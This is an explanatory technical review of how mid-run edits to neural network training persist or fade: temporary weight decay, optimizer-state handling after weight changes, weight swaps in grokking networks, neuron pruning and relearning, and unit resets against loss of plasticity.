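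The evidence at 1.4 billion weights is more limited because Arefin and colleagues have no record of the unedited twin's relative steps, though they do know the norms. Between updates 14,000 and 25,200, the gap in squared norm grew by 17 to 39 percent in the matrices they report. The twin's squared norms roughly doubled over the same period, so the gap shrank relative to them.

The benefit can last through a lot of further training. In a model with 162 million weights trained for 64,000 updates, 20 times the usual amount of training for its size, weight decay during the first tenth of the run still left a gain of 0.034 nats at the end.

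### Do the larger steps cause the gain?

Arefin and colleagues removed the differences in norm by adapting Hyperball, a method from Wen and colleagues that returns each matrix to a fixed norm after every update. They could then make the relative steps match those recorded in either the early-decay run or its unedited twin. Across three seeds, using the early-decay run's steps gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 nats lower than using the twin's, somewhat more than the 0.0171 nats between the two original runs. None of these replays used weight decay, so shrinking the weights is not needed for the gain.

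The researchers then switched between the recordings at update 320, when decay had ended in the original run. Replaying the twin's steps before that point and the early-decay steps afterwards produced 0.0181 of the 0.0221-nat advantage, so about four fifths of the replayed gain arose after the edit was over. Replaying the early-decay steps only up to update 320, then continuing with ordinary Muon, produced only 0.0003 nats.

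Another test comes close to a one-off edit in the middle of a run. At the point where decay ended, the researchers took the model trained without early decay and rescaled each hidden-layer matrix to the norm of its counterpart in the decayed model. They kept the matrices' directions and the optimizer state unchanged, then resumed training on the original data. In the 162-million-weight model, this single edit produced 96 percent of the gain from early decay. The reverse edit, which gave the decayed model the larger norms of the other model, removed 97 percent of the gain. With 405 million weights, the figures were 91 and 71 percent. Shrinking the matrices made the two models worse at first, by 0.062 and 0.174 nats at the next evaluation, and better only after further training.

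Like weight decay, a temporary penalty on overlap between the columns of certain matrices lowered their norms and left larger relative steps. It improved the final loss by 0.015 nats when applied at the start of training and worsened it by 0.021 nats when applied from 60 percent onward.

The 71 percent figure suggests that something besides the norms also persists, and Arefin and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They don't explain why these particular steps help, and larger steps are not always better. When they continued with weaker decay after the window, the steps stayed larger than if decay had stopped, but the gain fell from 0.0171 to 0.0071 nats. They also don't claim that the effect holds for every optimizer. With AdamW, early decay helped a model with 162 million weights but hurt one with 405 million.

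In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the delay. When they trained models with different learning rates and norms but the same ratio of learning rate to norm, the average gap between the loss curves was below 0.005 nats in all 26 comparisons. In their account, a larger ratio speeds up learning but also adds noise to the weights, which temporarily raises the loss. As the steps shrink, the noise fades and the extra progress becomes visible. This would also explain why a late window does harm, since it adds noise with little time left for it to fade. But they developed the account for decay that stays on and did not test it on temporary decay.

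If temporary decay works mainly as an indirect learning-rate schedule, a better learning rate should capture some of its benefit. Tuning runs by Arefin and colleagues suggest it does. Raising the base rate from 0.01 to 0.04 improved the 162-million-weight model without decay by 0.077 nats, about five times the gain from early decay at the original rate. With the best tested rates, early decay's advantage over no decay fell from 0.015 to 0.009 nats in that model and from 0.025 to 0.010 nats in the 405-million-weight model. Arefin and colleagues did not repeat the tuning at 1.4 billion weights, so the 0.0275-nat gain there may be partly due to a learning rate that was too low.

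### Image classifiers and later fine-tuning

Temporary weight decay had already shown lasting effects in image classifiers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained networks for 200 epochs and switched decay on or off at different points. Networks with decay for only the first 100 epochs had a test error of about 5 percent, the same as networks with decay throughout. When decay began at epoch 50, the error was about 7 percent. Applying decay for just 50 epochs raised final accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at epoch 0, but by only 0.24 when it began at epoch 50. They concluded that regularization has a critical learning period, like the one for blurred images.

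In both experiments, early decay works better than late decay, but the benefit seems to arise at different times. Golatkar and colleagues attribute the benefit to the window itself. Their network with the earliest window was the most accurate, even though it had a lower effective learning rate for most of training than networks with later windows. In the Muon replays, most of the gain came from larger steps after the window. One possible reason for the difference is that the classifiers saw the same images many times and reached almost zero training loss, so decay could help only by improving their performance on new images. The language models were still learning to predict their training text when the run ended.

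Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also help after it stops. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) reports that using it early and then disabling it lowers the final training loss.

Stronger weight decay during pretraining can improve a model's performance after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with AdamW at different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on other data. This is further from a mid-run edit, because the decay lasts for all of pretraining and a different kind of training follows. For models with a billion weights and 140 training tokens per weight, pretraining loss was lowest, at 2.609, with the usual λ of 0.1. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both of those models performed better after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

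Smaller weights might be the cause here too, because they would make each fine-tuning step relatively larger. But when Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate for a version of the model trained on less data, the advantage remained, so step size is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest three other explanations: internal representations that are easier for a simple classifier to separate, simpler attention matrices, and less overfitting to the pretraining data. Their evidence for these is correlational. They caution that for very large models, or models trained for much longer, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

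## Weights replaced mid-run, and what the optimizer carries over

Arefin and colleagues rescaled weight matrices mid-run without changing their directions, so the model kept what it had learned. Two studies from 2026 instead overwrote learned weights and then continued training on the same data. Their networks were small, but the experiments were otherwise very close to a mid-run edit.

Such an edit also leaves the optimizer with averages of gradients computed for the old weights, a problem that fine-tuning a finished model usually avoids. The experimenter has to keep these averages, clear them, or convert them to suit the new weights. A poor choice can distort later training, and the distortion is easy to mistake for an effect of the edit.

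### New output weights at epoch 40

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers on data with some labels replaced at random. In such training, accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rises, then falls as the network memorizes the wrong labels. But the last hidden layer often separated the true classes better than the network's answers did, so a new output layer could recover some of the lost accuracy.

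To build a new output layer, Ketha and Ramaswamy passed the training images through the network and grouped the activations of the last hidden layer by label. For each group, they computed the direction along which the activations extend furthest from zero and scaled it to length 1. They used these directions as the output weights and set the output biases to zero. The procedure needs no clean labels. In most of the networks, replacing the layer at any epoch in the later part of training immediately raised test accuracy. It did not help ResNet-18, a deeper network whose later layers separated the true classes no better than its predictions did.

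To test whether the gain lasts, they replaced the output weights at epoch 40 and trained for 60 more epochs. The wrong labels were still in the data, so continued training rewarded the memorization that the edit had reduced. Test accuracy typically jumped at the edit and then often declined, though usually not as far as in the unedited run.

The outcome varied a lot between networks. Convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing lost little of the gain when a small or moderate number of labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the same kind of network improved only briefly, and then the edited and unedited runs followed similar curves. A fully connected network on CIFAR-10 ended up less accurate with the edit than without it when 80 percent of the labels were randomized.

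Each of these results comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance. The edit also changed the network's confidence as well as its choice of class. Scaling all the output weights together leaves the network's choices the same but changes its confidence, and therefore its loss. Setting every direction to length 1 may therefore have caused later training to change the weights even where the new choices were good. The most accurate approach at any epoch was usually to leave the network unedited and apply the same procedure as a separate classifier to a well-chosen layer.

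### Norms and directions swapped between runs

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) replaced all the weights at once in one-layer transformers learning addition or multiplication modulo 59. On such tasks, a network often memorizes its training examples early and starts to answer new ones correctly only much later, which researchers call *grokking*.

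All the weights of a network form one long vector, with a norm and a direction. Truong took checkpoints from two runs with different random seeds, both before grokking, combined the norm of one with the direction of the other, and continued training on the same task. Networks that solve these tasks represent numbers by waves of certain frequencies, and each of 32 seeds per task ended with its own mix of frequencies. Truong used this mix to identify the solution that the combined network reached.

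In all 40 combinations, the finished network's fingerprint was closer to that of the run that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle from the original did not produce this effect, so the transfer depended on what the other run had learned and not just on the size of the change. The norm had no measurable effect on the fingerprint, but it moved the onset of grokking about 30 percent of the way towards that of the run that supplied it.

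Truong also turned the direction only part of the way towards the other run's. The outcome was nearly all or nothing, with training returning to the original run's solution below some threshold and reaching the other run's solution above it. On modular addition, networks with large norms, which were still far from grokking, switched solutions at 24 to 30 percent of the full turn. Those with small norms, which were close to grokking, switched only at 64 to 89 percent. Whether an edit of a given size lasted could therefore depend on how far training had progressed. But norm and progress went together in these networks, so the experiment doesn't show which of them sets the threshold.

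These edits also faced unusually little opposing pressure from training. Both solutions solve the task, so there was no obvious reason for the network to return to the old one. An edit that removes something useful is less likely to survive.

Truong repeated the full swaps with three kinds of optimizer state: cleared averages, averages from the original run and averages from the other run. The fingerprint followed the direction in 119 of 120 cases, and the choice of state moved the threshold by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. One likely reason for the small effect is that the second moment, with a decay setting of 0.98, averaged over only about 50 steps in these runs. The networks were still reorganizing their solutions more than 1,000 steps after grokking, long after any inherited averages had faded.

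### Stale momentum

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) named a problem "stale momentum". In networks where only a few units are active at a time, the optimizer keeps changing the weights of inactive units according to an average of old gradients. In their experiments, this left many units permanently inactive, especially under Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp. Gradient descent without momentum avoided the problem.

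A similar thing happens after an edit. Suppose the first moment of a weight is *m* when someone overwrites the weight, the decay setting is 0.9, and no new gradient arrives. Each step multiplies the average by 0.9 and then moves the weight by the learning rate η times the result. The total movement is

η · m · (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = η · m · 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9ηm

The weight therefore moves by nine times the learning rate times the momentum. Half of this movement happens within seven steps, and 90 percent within 22.

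Adam also divides by √v, so its total is about 9ηm/√v. If the old gradients were all the same, m/√v is 1. If they were pure noise, it is typically about 0.23. At the OLMo 2 peak learning rate of 0.0004, the total movement would be 0.0036 in the first case and about 0.0008 in the second. Weights in language models often start with a standard deviation of around 0.02, so stale momentum moves an edited weight by between 4 and 18 percent of that standard deviation. The movement continues in the direction of the old updates, which need not lead back to the old value, so stale momentum is better described as disturbing the edit than as reversing it.

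A small disturbance can still matter if the edit relies on exact zeros. In *Exact Network Surgery*, Khemais (2026) analyzes a block of new layers whose output is multiplied by an adjustable gate. If the gate and the block's output weights are both zero, their gradients are also zero, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the value of the other. In a 600-step test, the gradients stayed at exactly zero and the block learned nothing.

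This only works if the optimizer's averages are also zero, as they are for a new block. Suppose a developer instead disables a trained component by zeroing two weights that act one after the other. Any leftover momentum moves both weights off zero, and they receive gradients again. If the component helps fit the data, training can then rebuild it. Clearing the first moment of both weights would have kept them at zero under ordinary updates, including weight decay.

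### Cleared averages with an old step counter

Clearing the averages has its own risk, which comes from Adam's correction for the first steps of a run. The averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides *m* by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and *v* by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps so far. If the first gradient is *g*, *m* is 0.1g and *v* is 0.001g². The correction turns them into *g* and g², so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate.

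Late in a run, both divisors are practically 1. If someone clears the averages of a few weights but leaves the step counter alone, the correction no longer does anything, and the next update has the size

η · 0.1|g| / √(0.001g²) = η · 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.16η

The size of the gradient cancels out, so even a weight with a tiny gradient moves this far. If the gradient then stays constant, the updates grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step and are still 3.2 times the learning rate at step 100. This mistake is easy to make because common software keeps one counter for a whole weight matrix.

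Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, use the figure of 3.16 to explain sudden jumps in the loss. They trained language models with only some weights active, regularly switching some off and activating others. In a model with 240 million weights, the loss jumped after these exchanges, but not when they only switched weights off. The jumps shrank or disappeared when they kept Adam's averages for the newly activated weights. To prevent the jumps, they restarted the step counter for each activated weight and raised its learning rate gradually from zero.

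The size of the problem depends on the optimizer's settings. Many language models are trained with a second-moment decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999. The first update is then only 0.1 / √0.05, or about 0.45, times the learning rate, and with a constant gradient, later updates never exceed about 1.1 times the learning rate. A mismatched step counter may have contributed to the stall in training after Şahin and colleagues cleared the optimizer state of reset attention heads.

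Fresh averages can also create a false impression of how a model responds to an edit. Khemais inserted a gated block into a small model trained on Shakespeare, either at step 500 or at step 2,500. The gate started at 1 and shrank over the next 1,200 steps to 0.52 after the early insertion and 0.37 after the late one. Training seemed to suppress the new block, and to do so faster in a more mature model. Khemais then repeated both runs, changing only the block's initial second moments from zero to the average level of the model's output layer, which made the block's first updates smaller. The gate shrank 6.9 times more slowly after the early insertion and 11.6 times more slowly after the late one, so it now shrank faster after the early insertion.

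These are exploratory results from one seed. Larger second moments slow down every change in the block, so the gate might still reach the same low value after enough steps. The gate is also a poor measure of what the block does. In another test, the block had its largest effect on the output in the run where the gate ended smallest, because the signal entering the gate had grown 45-fold. Still, the comparison shows that most of the apparent difference between early and late insertion came from the optimizer.

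### Keeping, clearing or transforming the averages

In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) studied edits that change a model's weights but none of its outputs. An attention head computes its scores from the product of its query and key matrices, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. Continued training can still make the edited and unedited models diverge, because the optimizer updates each matrix separately.

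Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, and the target is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step lowers each weight by 0.01, and the output falls to about 0.98. If the weights are rescaled to 100 and 0.01 before the step, the output is still 1, but the same step changes them to 99.99 and 0. The output then falls to 0 because the step, though far too small for the large weight, is big enough to erase the small one.

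Kim tested such an edit on a language model with 123.8 million weights, using seven random seeds. After 10,000 training steps, Kim cleared the optimizer state and rescaled pairs of matrices in every layer but the first, by a factor that reached about 100 in the deepest layer. The edit initially changed the loss by less than 0.0001. Training then continued on the same text for 5,000 steps with a new learning-rate schedule. By the end, the edited model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unedited copy, which means its loss was about 0.17 nats higher.

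The unedited twin also started with cleared averages, so clearing them alone cannot explain the gap. Kim nearly eliminated the gap by rescaling each query-key pair to equal norms at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards. Without this rescaling, the query and key norms still differed by a factor of up to about 460 at the end. The edit had partly survived in the weights, and although it had no effect on behavior at first, it eventually caused a substantial loss of quality. In the first toy example, by contrast, the displaced weight has its largest effect immediately after the edit.

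Kim compared ways of handling Adam's averages in a smaller model with 31 million weights. Doubling a matrix halves its gradients, so one option is to halve *m* and divide *v* by four to match. The table shows perplexity after 2,500 more steps. The penalty is the average difference between edited and unedited runs with the same seed.

| Adam's averages after the edit | Unedited run | Edited run | Penalty |
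|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 23.27 | 23.54 | 0.277 |
| Kept unchanged | 23.91 | 23.96 | 0.056 |
| Kept and transformed | 23.92 | 23.97 | 0.058 |

The fivefold difference in harm in the first row can't be attributed to clearing the averages alone, because the runs with cleared averages also began a new learning-rate schedule. They returned to the peak rate, while the other runs continued the old schedule, which had fallen to roughly a third of the peak. The mismatch between step and weight grows with the learning rate, so the new schedule alone could have widened the gap. Kim also warns against this attribution. The runs with cleared averages also finished with better perplexity, whether or not they were edited.

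The comparison between unchanged and transformed averages is cleaner because those runs shared a schedule. In a direct test, transforming the averages improved perplexity by only 0.002. These models used a decay rate of 0.95 for the second moment, which averages over about 20 steps, so outdated values soon lost most of their influence. Most of the penalty remained even with correctly transformed averages because, as Kim proves, the edited and unedited models stay equivalent under AdamW only if the learning rate, weight decay and constant ε also change separately for each rescaled weight.

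Stale averages did much more damage with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update. Kim trained a model with 101 million weights from ordinary starting values and equalized the norms of its matrix pairs every 100 steps. Across three seeds, perplexity averaged 30.12 when Kim left the momentum unchanged at each edit and 24.14 when Kim transformed it along with the weights. At these settings, Lion's momentum covers about 100 steps, the same as the interval between edits, so the untransformed momentum was always partly out of date. The runs without the transformation varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 10.56.

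Imbalances of this kind also arise without any edit. In Pythia 410M, a publicly released language model, the query and key norms came to differ by a factor of up to about six in the deeper layers during pretraining. Even at the same learning rate, an edited query matrix therefore receives updates of a different size, relative to its norm, than an edited key matrix does.

### Changing only the optimizer state

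In all these experiments, the weights changed too. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) isolated the optimizer's contribution by swapping Adam's averages between networks without changing the weights. The swap does not affect a network's current outputs, so any difference in later training must come from the averages.

The small networks compressed two noisy signals into two numbers and reconstructed both. Networks from two different training histories favored the same signal and were about as accurate as each other on both. In one history, the favored signal was always the clearer one. In the other, the clearer signal changed from batch to batch, but errors on the favored signal counted for more.

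Takahashi and colleagues then trained both kinds of network for ten updates that favored the other signal. They measured the shift on an index of relative accuracy from −1 to 1. Networks whose earlier training had a consistently clear signal shifted 0.197 further, on average over 40 seeds. Exchanging the optimizer's second moments reversed the difference to −0.127. Exchanging the first moments had little effect, and clearing the whole optimizer state almost removed the difference.

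The networks that adapted faster had smaller second moments and therefore took larger steps. Takahashi and colleagues traced the smaller second moments to gradients that cancelled during the first history. The gradients for the two signals mostly pointed in opposite directions, so their sum was small even though each was sizeable. Adam computes the second moment by averaging the square of that sum, so the second moment was small too.

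Training can therefore undo the same edit at different speeds in two checkpoints that behave alike, at least at first. In these experiments, the difference peaked after 10 to 20 updates and was practically zero by update 500, although the second moment nominally covered 1,000 steps. With the optimizer state cleared, a smaller difference of 0.027 still appeared by update 50, and it must have come from the weights.

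### Resets in reinforcement learning

Clearing the optimizer state regularly can be useful even when nobody edits the weights. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tested this on Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. Rainbow estimates future rewards, and its training targets come partly from a frozen older copy of the network, which the standard procedure replaces every 8,000 updates. Each replacement abruptly changes the loss but not the weights being trained.

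Asadi and colleagues measured how closely the first moment aligned with the current gradient, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average over 12 games was 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after. Clearing both averages and the step counter at every replacement improved the scores for all the intervals they tested except an interval of one update, where the averages never accumulate anything.

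They attribute the benefit to the removal of outdated gradients, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Stale momentum fades within a few dozen of the 8,000 updates, and even the second moment is mostly renewed after a few thousand. Clearing the state at random times also helped, though less. A full reset may also help by temporarily making the updates larger, because bias-corrected averages of only one or two gradients cancel out little noise. The experiment shows that a complete reset can be harmless or helpful when the target changes, which is a different situation from replacing the weights.

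### How long the optimizer state can matter

The first moment carried over from before the edit becomes irrelevant within a few dozen steps at the usual decay rate of 0.9. The second moment takes longer, and how long depends on how much the edit changed the gradients.

If an edit makes a weight's gradients ten times smaller, the second moment has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 4,600 steps at a setting of 0.999 and about 90 steps at 0.95. Until then the weight moves too slowly, so it stays near its edited value for longer. If the gradients become ten times larger, as they might after an edit that badly damages the model, the weight moves too fast. With a constant gradient and a setting of 0.999, its updates reach about five times the learning rate after some 20 steps. Training then repairs the damage sooner than it would with a fully reset state, where each update would equal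 the learning rate. Many runs cap the total size of the gradient, which would weaken this effect.

The optimizer's averages contain information about past gradients, but no copy of the old weights. They cannot restore a removed ability without new gradients that favor it. They usually affect the speed of recovery, over tens or hundreds of steps and in extreme cases a few thousand. Differences that remain much later are more likely to come from the weights, the data or the learning-rate schedule.

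A brief disturbance can still decide the result when an edit leaves the model at or near the boundary between two outcomes. Two weights at exactly zero may stay there or start to grow, depending on whether any momentum is left. In the grokking networks, a change of direction close to the threshold could lead to either solution, and the choice of optimizer state moved that threshold slightly. Frequent edits are another exception, because each one makes the optimizer's averages outdated before they have recovered from the last.

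Researchers can test for all of this by running the same edit twice, once keeping the optimizer's averages and once clearing them, as Truong did. Both runs need the same learning-rate schedule and correctly restarted step counters, and each needs an unedited control run treated the same way. If the results agree after the first few thousand steps, the optimizer state is unlikely to explain whether the edit lasted.

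## Units pruned or reset during training

A *unit*, or neuron, in a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result through its outgoing weights. Experimenters edit units in three main ways. They can zero a unit's weights once and then let training update them as usual. They can apply a *mask*, which forces the chosen weights back to zero after every update. Or they can *reset* the unit by giving it new random weights so that training can put it to a new use.

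A mask that holds pruned weights at zero guarantees that the edit survives in the weights, so the only uncertainty is whether other units take over the lost function. Weights zeroed only once may grow back, depending on which weights the edit covers. Resetting a unit has the opposite aim to pruning, and it fails if further training leaves the new unit unused.

### When a zeroed unit grows back

Consider a unit with one incoming weight *u* and one outgoing weight *v*. If the unit passes its sum on unchanged, an input *x* contributes u · v · x to the network's output. Let *s* be the rate at which the loss falls as this contribution grows. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent changes the two weights by

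Δu = η · s · x · v

Δv = η · s · x · u

Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight. If an edit zeroes only *v*, the unit's contribution disappears, but *v* still receives a gradient because *u* is intact. It leaves zero at the next step, and from then on *u* receives a gradient too. If the edit zeroes both weights, both changes are exactly zero. Noise between batches doesn't move them, because the gradient is zero for every example, and weight decay leaves zeros unchanged.

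Suppose *s* and *x* stay at 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and *u* is 0.1. After an edit that zeroes only *v*, plain gradient descent raises *v* to 0.1 in about 88 steps. If the edit zeroes both weights and something then moves each to 0.0001, they need almost 700 steps to reach 0.1, because they grow by 1 percent per step. Adam would need considerably fewer steps in the second case.

Anything that changes one of the weights without using its gradient breaks the deadlock. Leftover momentum can do this, as in the earlier example of a disabled component, and so can random noise or resetting the weight to a random value. Many units also add a constant, called a *bias*, to their weighted sum. If the bias isn't zero, the unit produces an output even when all its incoming weights are zero, so its outgoing weights receive gradients again.

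Whether a unit recovers also depends on its activation function. The common ReLU function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Common software treats its slope at exactly zero as zero, so zeroing only a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias is enough to create the deadlock. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, has a slope of one half at zero, so a GELU unit zeroed the same way would recover if its outgoing weights were intact.

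### Location neurons pruned from fine-tuned models

Even if a unit stays at zero, the rest of the network can relearn what that unit did. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on the language models DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but their results list 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million.

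They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. To locate the concept of place names, they ranked all the neurons by the size of the difference between their average activation on words for places and their average on other words. They zeroed the weights of the top half, then retrained the models on the same task for up to eight epochs.

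Training resumed on the same data, so this experiment is closer to a resumed run than most experiments on finished models are. The training also worked against the edit about as directly as it could, since the text contained thousands of labelled place names. Each epoch had nearly 1,900 updates, with about 15,000 sentences in total and eight per update.

The table shows F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and 1 is a perfect score.

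| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The edit didn't survive in DistilBERT's behaviour, as the model regained 98 percent of the lost score within two epochs. In a single run, on place names alone, its score fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs and 0.955 after eight.

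The pruning probably survived in the weights, but Lo and colleagues leave this unclear. They describe multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, but don't say whether they applied it again during retraining. The captions to their diagrams of the retrained models imply that the pruned neurons stayed inactive, but their pseudocode allows a pruned neuron to be among those that recover the concept. If the edit zeroed the incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases together, the neurons could have stayed at zero during retraining without any mask.

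The experiment is weaker evidence about place names in particular. Removing half of the neurons is a very large edit, and it destroyed DistilBERT's ability to find names of every kind. When Lo and colleagues selected neurons for the names of people instead, the overall score fell to almost the same level, 0.037. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than pruning the location neurons, so the ranking didn't pick out the neurons the model most needed for the task. Lo and colleagues report no random baseline for DistilBERT, where performance fell the most.

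The speed of recovery is also hard to interpret. The models had learned the task in three epochs before pruning, so recovering in two doesn't show that they retained much task knowledge after the edit. DistilGPT2 ended well above its score before pruning, but an unpruned copy might have improved just as much with eight more epochs.

### Where the concept reappeared

In the original DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last of the six layers. After pruning and retraining, the last layer's share of strongly responsive neurons fell from 22 to 9 percent in DistilBERT, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14 to 20 percent. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26 to 8 percent, and the fifth layer's rose from 15 to 21 percent. In GPT-2, the strongly responsive neurons were spread more evenly across the layers.

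Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers, but part of this shift may come from how they measured it. Their score ranks each neuron against the others in the same model, so removing the top-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layer, raises the rank of the remaining neurons in other layers. After random pruning, which left many of the late neurons in place, the last layer's share rose from 7 to 28 percent.

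One neuron in DistilBERT's fifth layer provides more direct evidence. During retraining, it took on place names while keeping some of its old role. It originally responded most to words such as "1970" and "Bronze". After two epochs of retraining, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" was back near the top, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

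Neurons that recovered the concept tended to be ones that had responded to related words before the edit, although Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose. This overlap would make a second round of pruning less precise, because removing the neurons that now represent locations would also damage other functions. Pruning is more promising if training has already confined the concept to known weights, which a method called gradient routing aims to do.

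### Resetting units so that a network can keep learning

In *continual learning*, a network trains on a long series of changing tasks. Researchers edit units to bring them back into use and so counter *loss of plasticity*, a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. This decline is different from forgetting, which affects what the network learned before.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an image classifier on a sequence of thousands of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The network reached up to 88 percent accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

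One likely cause is a deadlock that can arise without any edit. If the weighted sum of a ReLU unit's inputs is negative for every example, the unit's output and slope are always zero. The zero output means its outgoing weights receive no gradient, and the zero slope means its incoming weights receive none either. The unit is "dead" even though none of its weights is zero. Changes in earlier layers can revive it by altering its inputs, but a unit in the first layer cannot recover this way. In a test on handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged for each task, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks.

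Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which adds a small number of resets to ordinary training. It tracks each unit's usefulness with a running average:

utility ← 0.99 · utility + 0.01 · |output| · (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later layers give its output little weight. After every gradient update, the algorithm does the following in each hidden layer:

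1. It adds 1 to the age of every unit and updates the utilities.
2. It counts the units whose age exceeds a *maturity threshold*, since only these are eligible for replacement.
3. It multiplies this count by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it selects the eligible unit with the lowest utility. It draws new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training, sets the outgoing weights to zero, and returns the unit's age and utility to zero. Then it subtracts 1 from the total.

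The new unit is like the example in which only *v* is zero. It has no immediate effect on the network's output, but its outgoing weights receive gradients and can grow. The optimizer's averages for these weights need the same care as after any other edit.

The maturity threshold is necessary because a new unit starts with zero utility and would otherwise be the next one replaced. In one experiment, Dohare and colleagues used a layer of 512 units, a replacement rate of 0.00001 and a threshold of 1,000 updates. At these settings, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 200 updates, so about five new units are protected at any time. By the time a unit becomes eligible for replacement, its utility reflects its recent contribution and hardly depends on its starting value of zero.

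In that experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. Without resets, it eventually became 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, but with continual backpropagation it showed no such loss. On the 5,000th two-way choice, a network with selective resets reached its best accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with about 125 for a network that started again from random weights. The resets preserved both the ability to learn and the earlier knowledge that was still useful.

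Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. Some of their results are less clear-cut. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough to keep performance improving over at least 5,000 two-way classification tasks. On the rearranged digits, the same penalty only slowed the decline, and units continued to die.

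The resets continue throughout training, so their success doesn't show how long the effect of a single reset midway through a run would last. They also target the units that contribute least, and removing those units creates little pressure during training to restore them.

### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in DQN, the Atari-playing program that Rainbow extends. They divided each neuron's average activation by the average for its layer and called the neuron *dormant* if the result was at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, only neurons that never activate count as dormant. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. Permanently removing them didn't affect the program's scores.

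Neurons in DQN seem to go dormant mainly because the training targets keep changing. Sokar and colleagues found that in an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they shuffled the labels during training, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

ReDo, a remedy for dormant neurons, checks the whole network at regular intervals and resets all the neurons below the dormancy threshold at once. Continual backpropagation instead replaces the least useful neurons at a fixed slow rate. Both methods give the neurons they reset new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. Across 17 games, ReDo prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred when DQN made more weight updates for each step of play.

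In another test, Sokar and colleagues found that the choice of neurons to reset was crucial. They reset a predetermined share every 1,000 steps, starting at 10 percent and gradually falling to zero. Performance collapsed when they chose neurons at random or picked the most active ones. DistilGPT2, by contrast, recovered from the random loss of half its neurons. One probable reason is that it was edited only once and then had thousands of updates to recover, while DQN underwent another round of resets after 1,000 steps. DQN's targets also come partly from its own predictions, so damage to the network can corrupt the targets it is trained on.

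A fixed threshold can also cause useful but rarely active neurons to be reset. The algorithm in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) instead records how many examples usually pass between each neuron's activations, and resets a neuron only if it has been inactive for unusually long by its own standard. A neuron that normally responds to one example in 1,000 can therefore stay inactive much longer before being reset than one that normally responds to every second example.

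They also analyze a single ReLU unit that has to learn a series of targets chosen by an opponent who knows its starting weights. Under gradient descent, the unit's average excess error never shrinks to zero, even with a penalty on large weights. If a perfect detector triggers a reset whenever the unit dies, the average shrinks to zero. This supports the idea that resets can fix something a weight penalty can't, but the result covers only one unit with an ideal detector.

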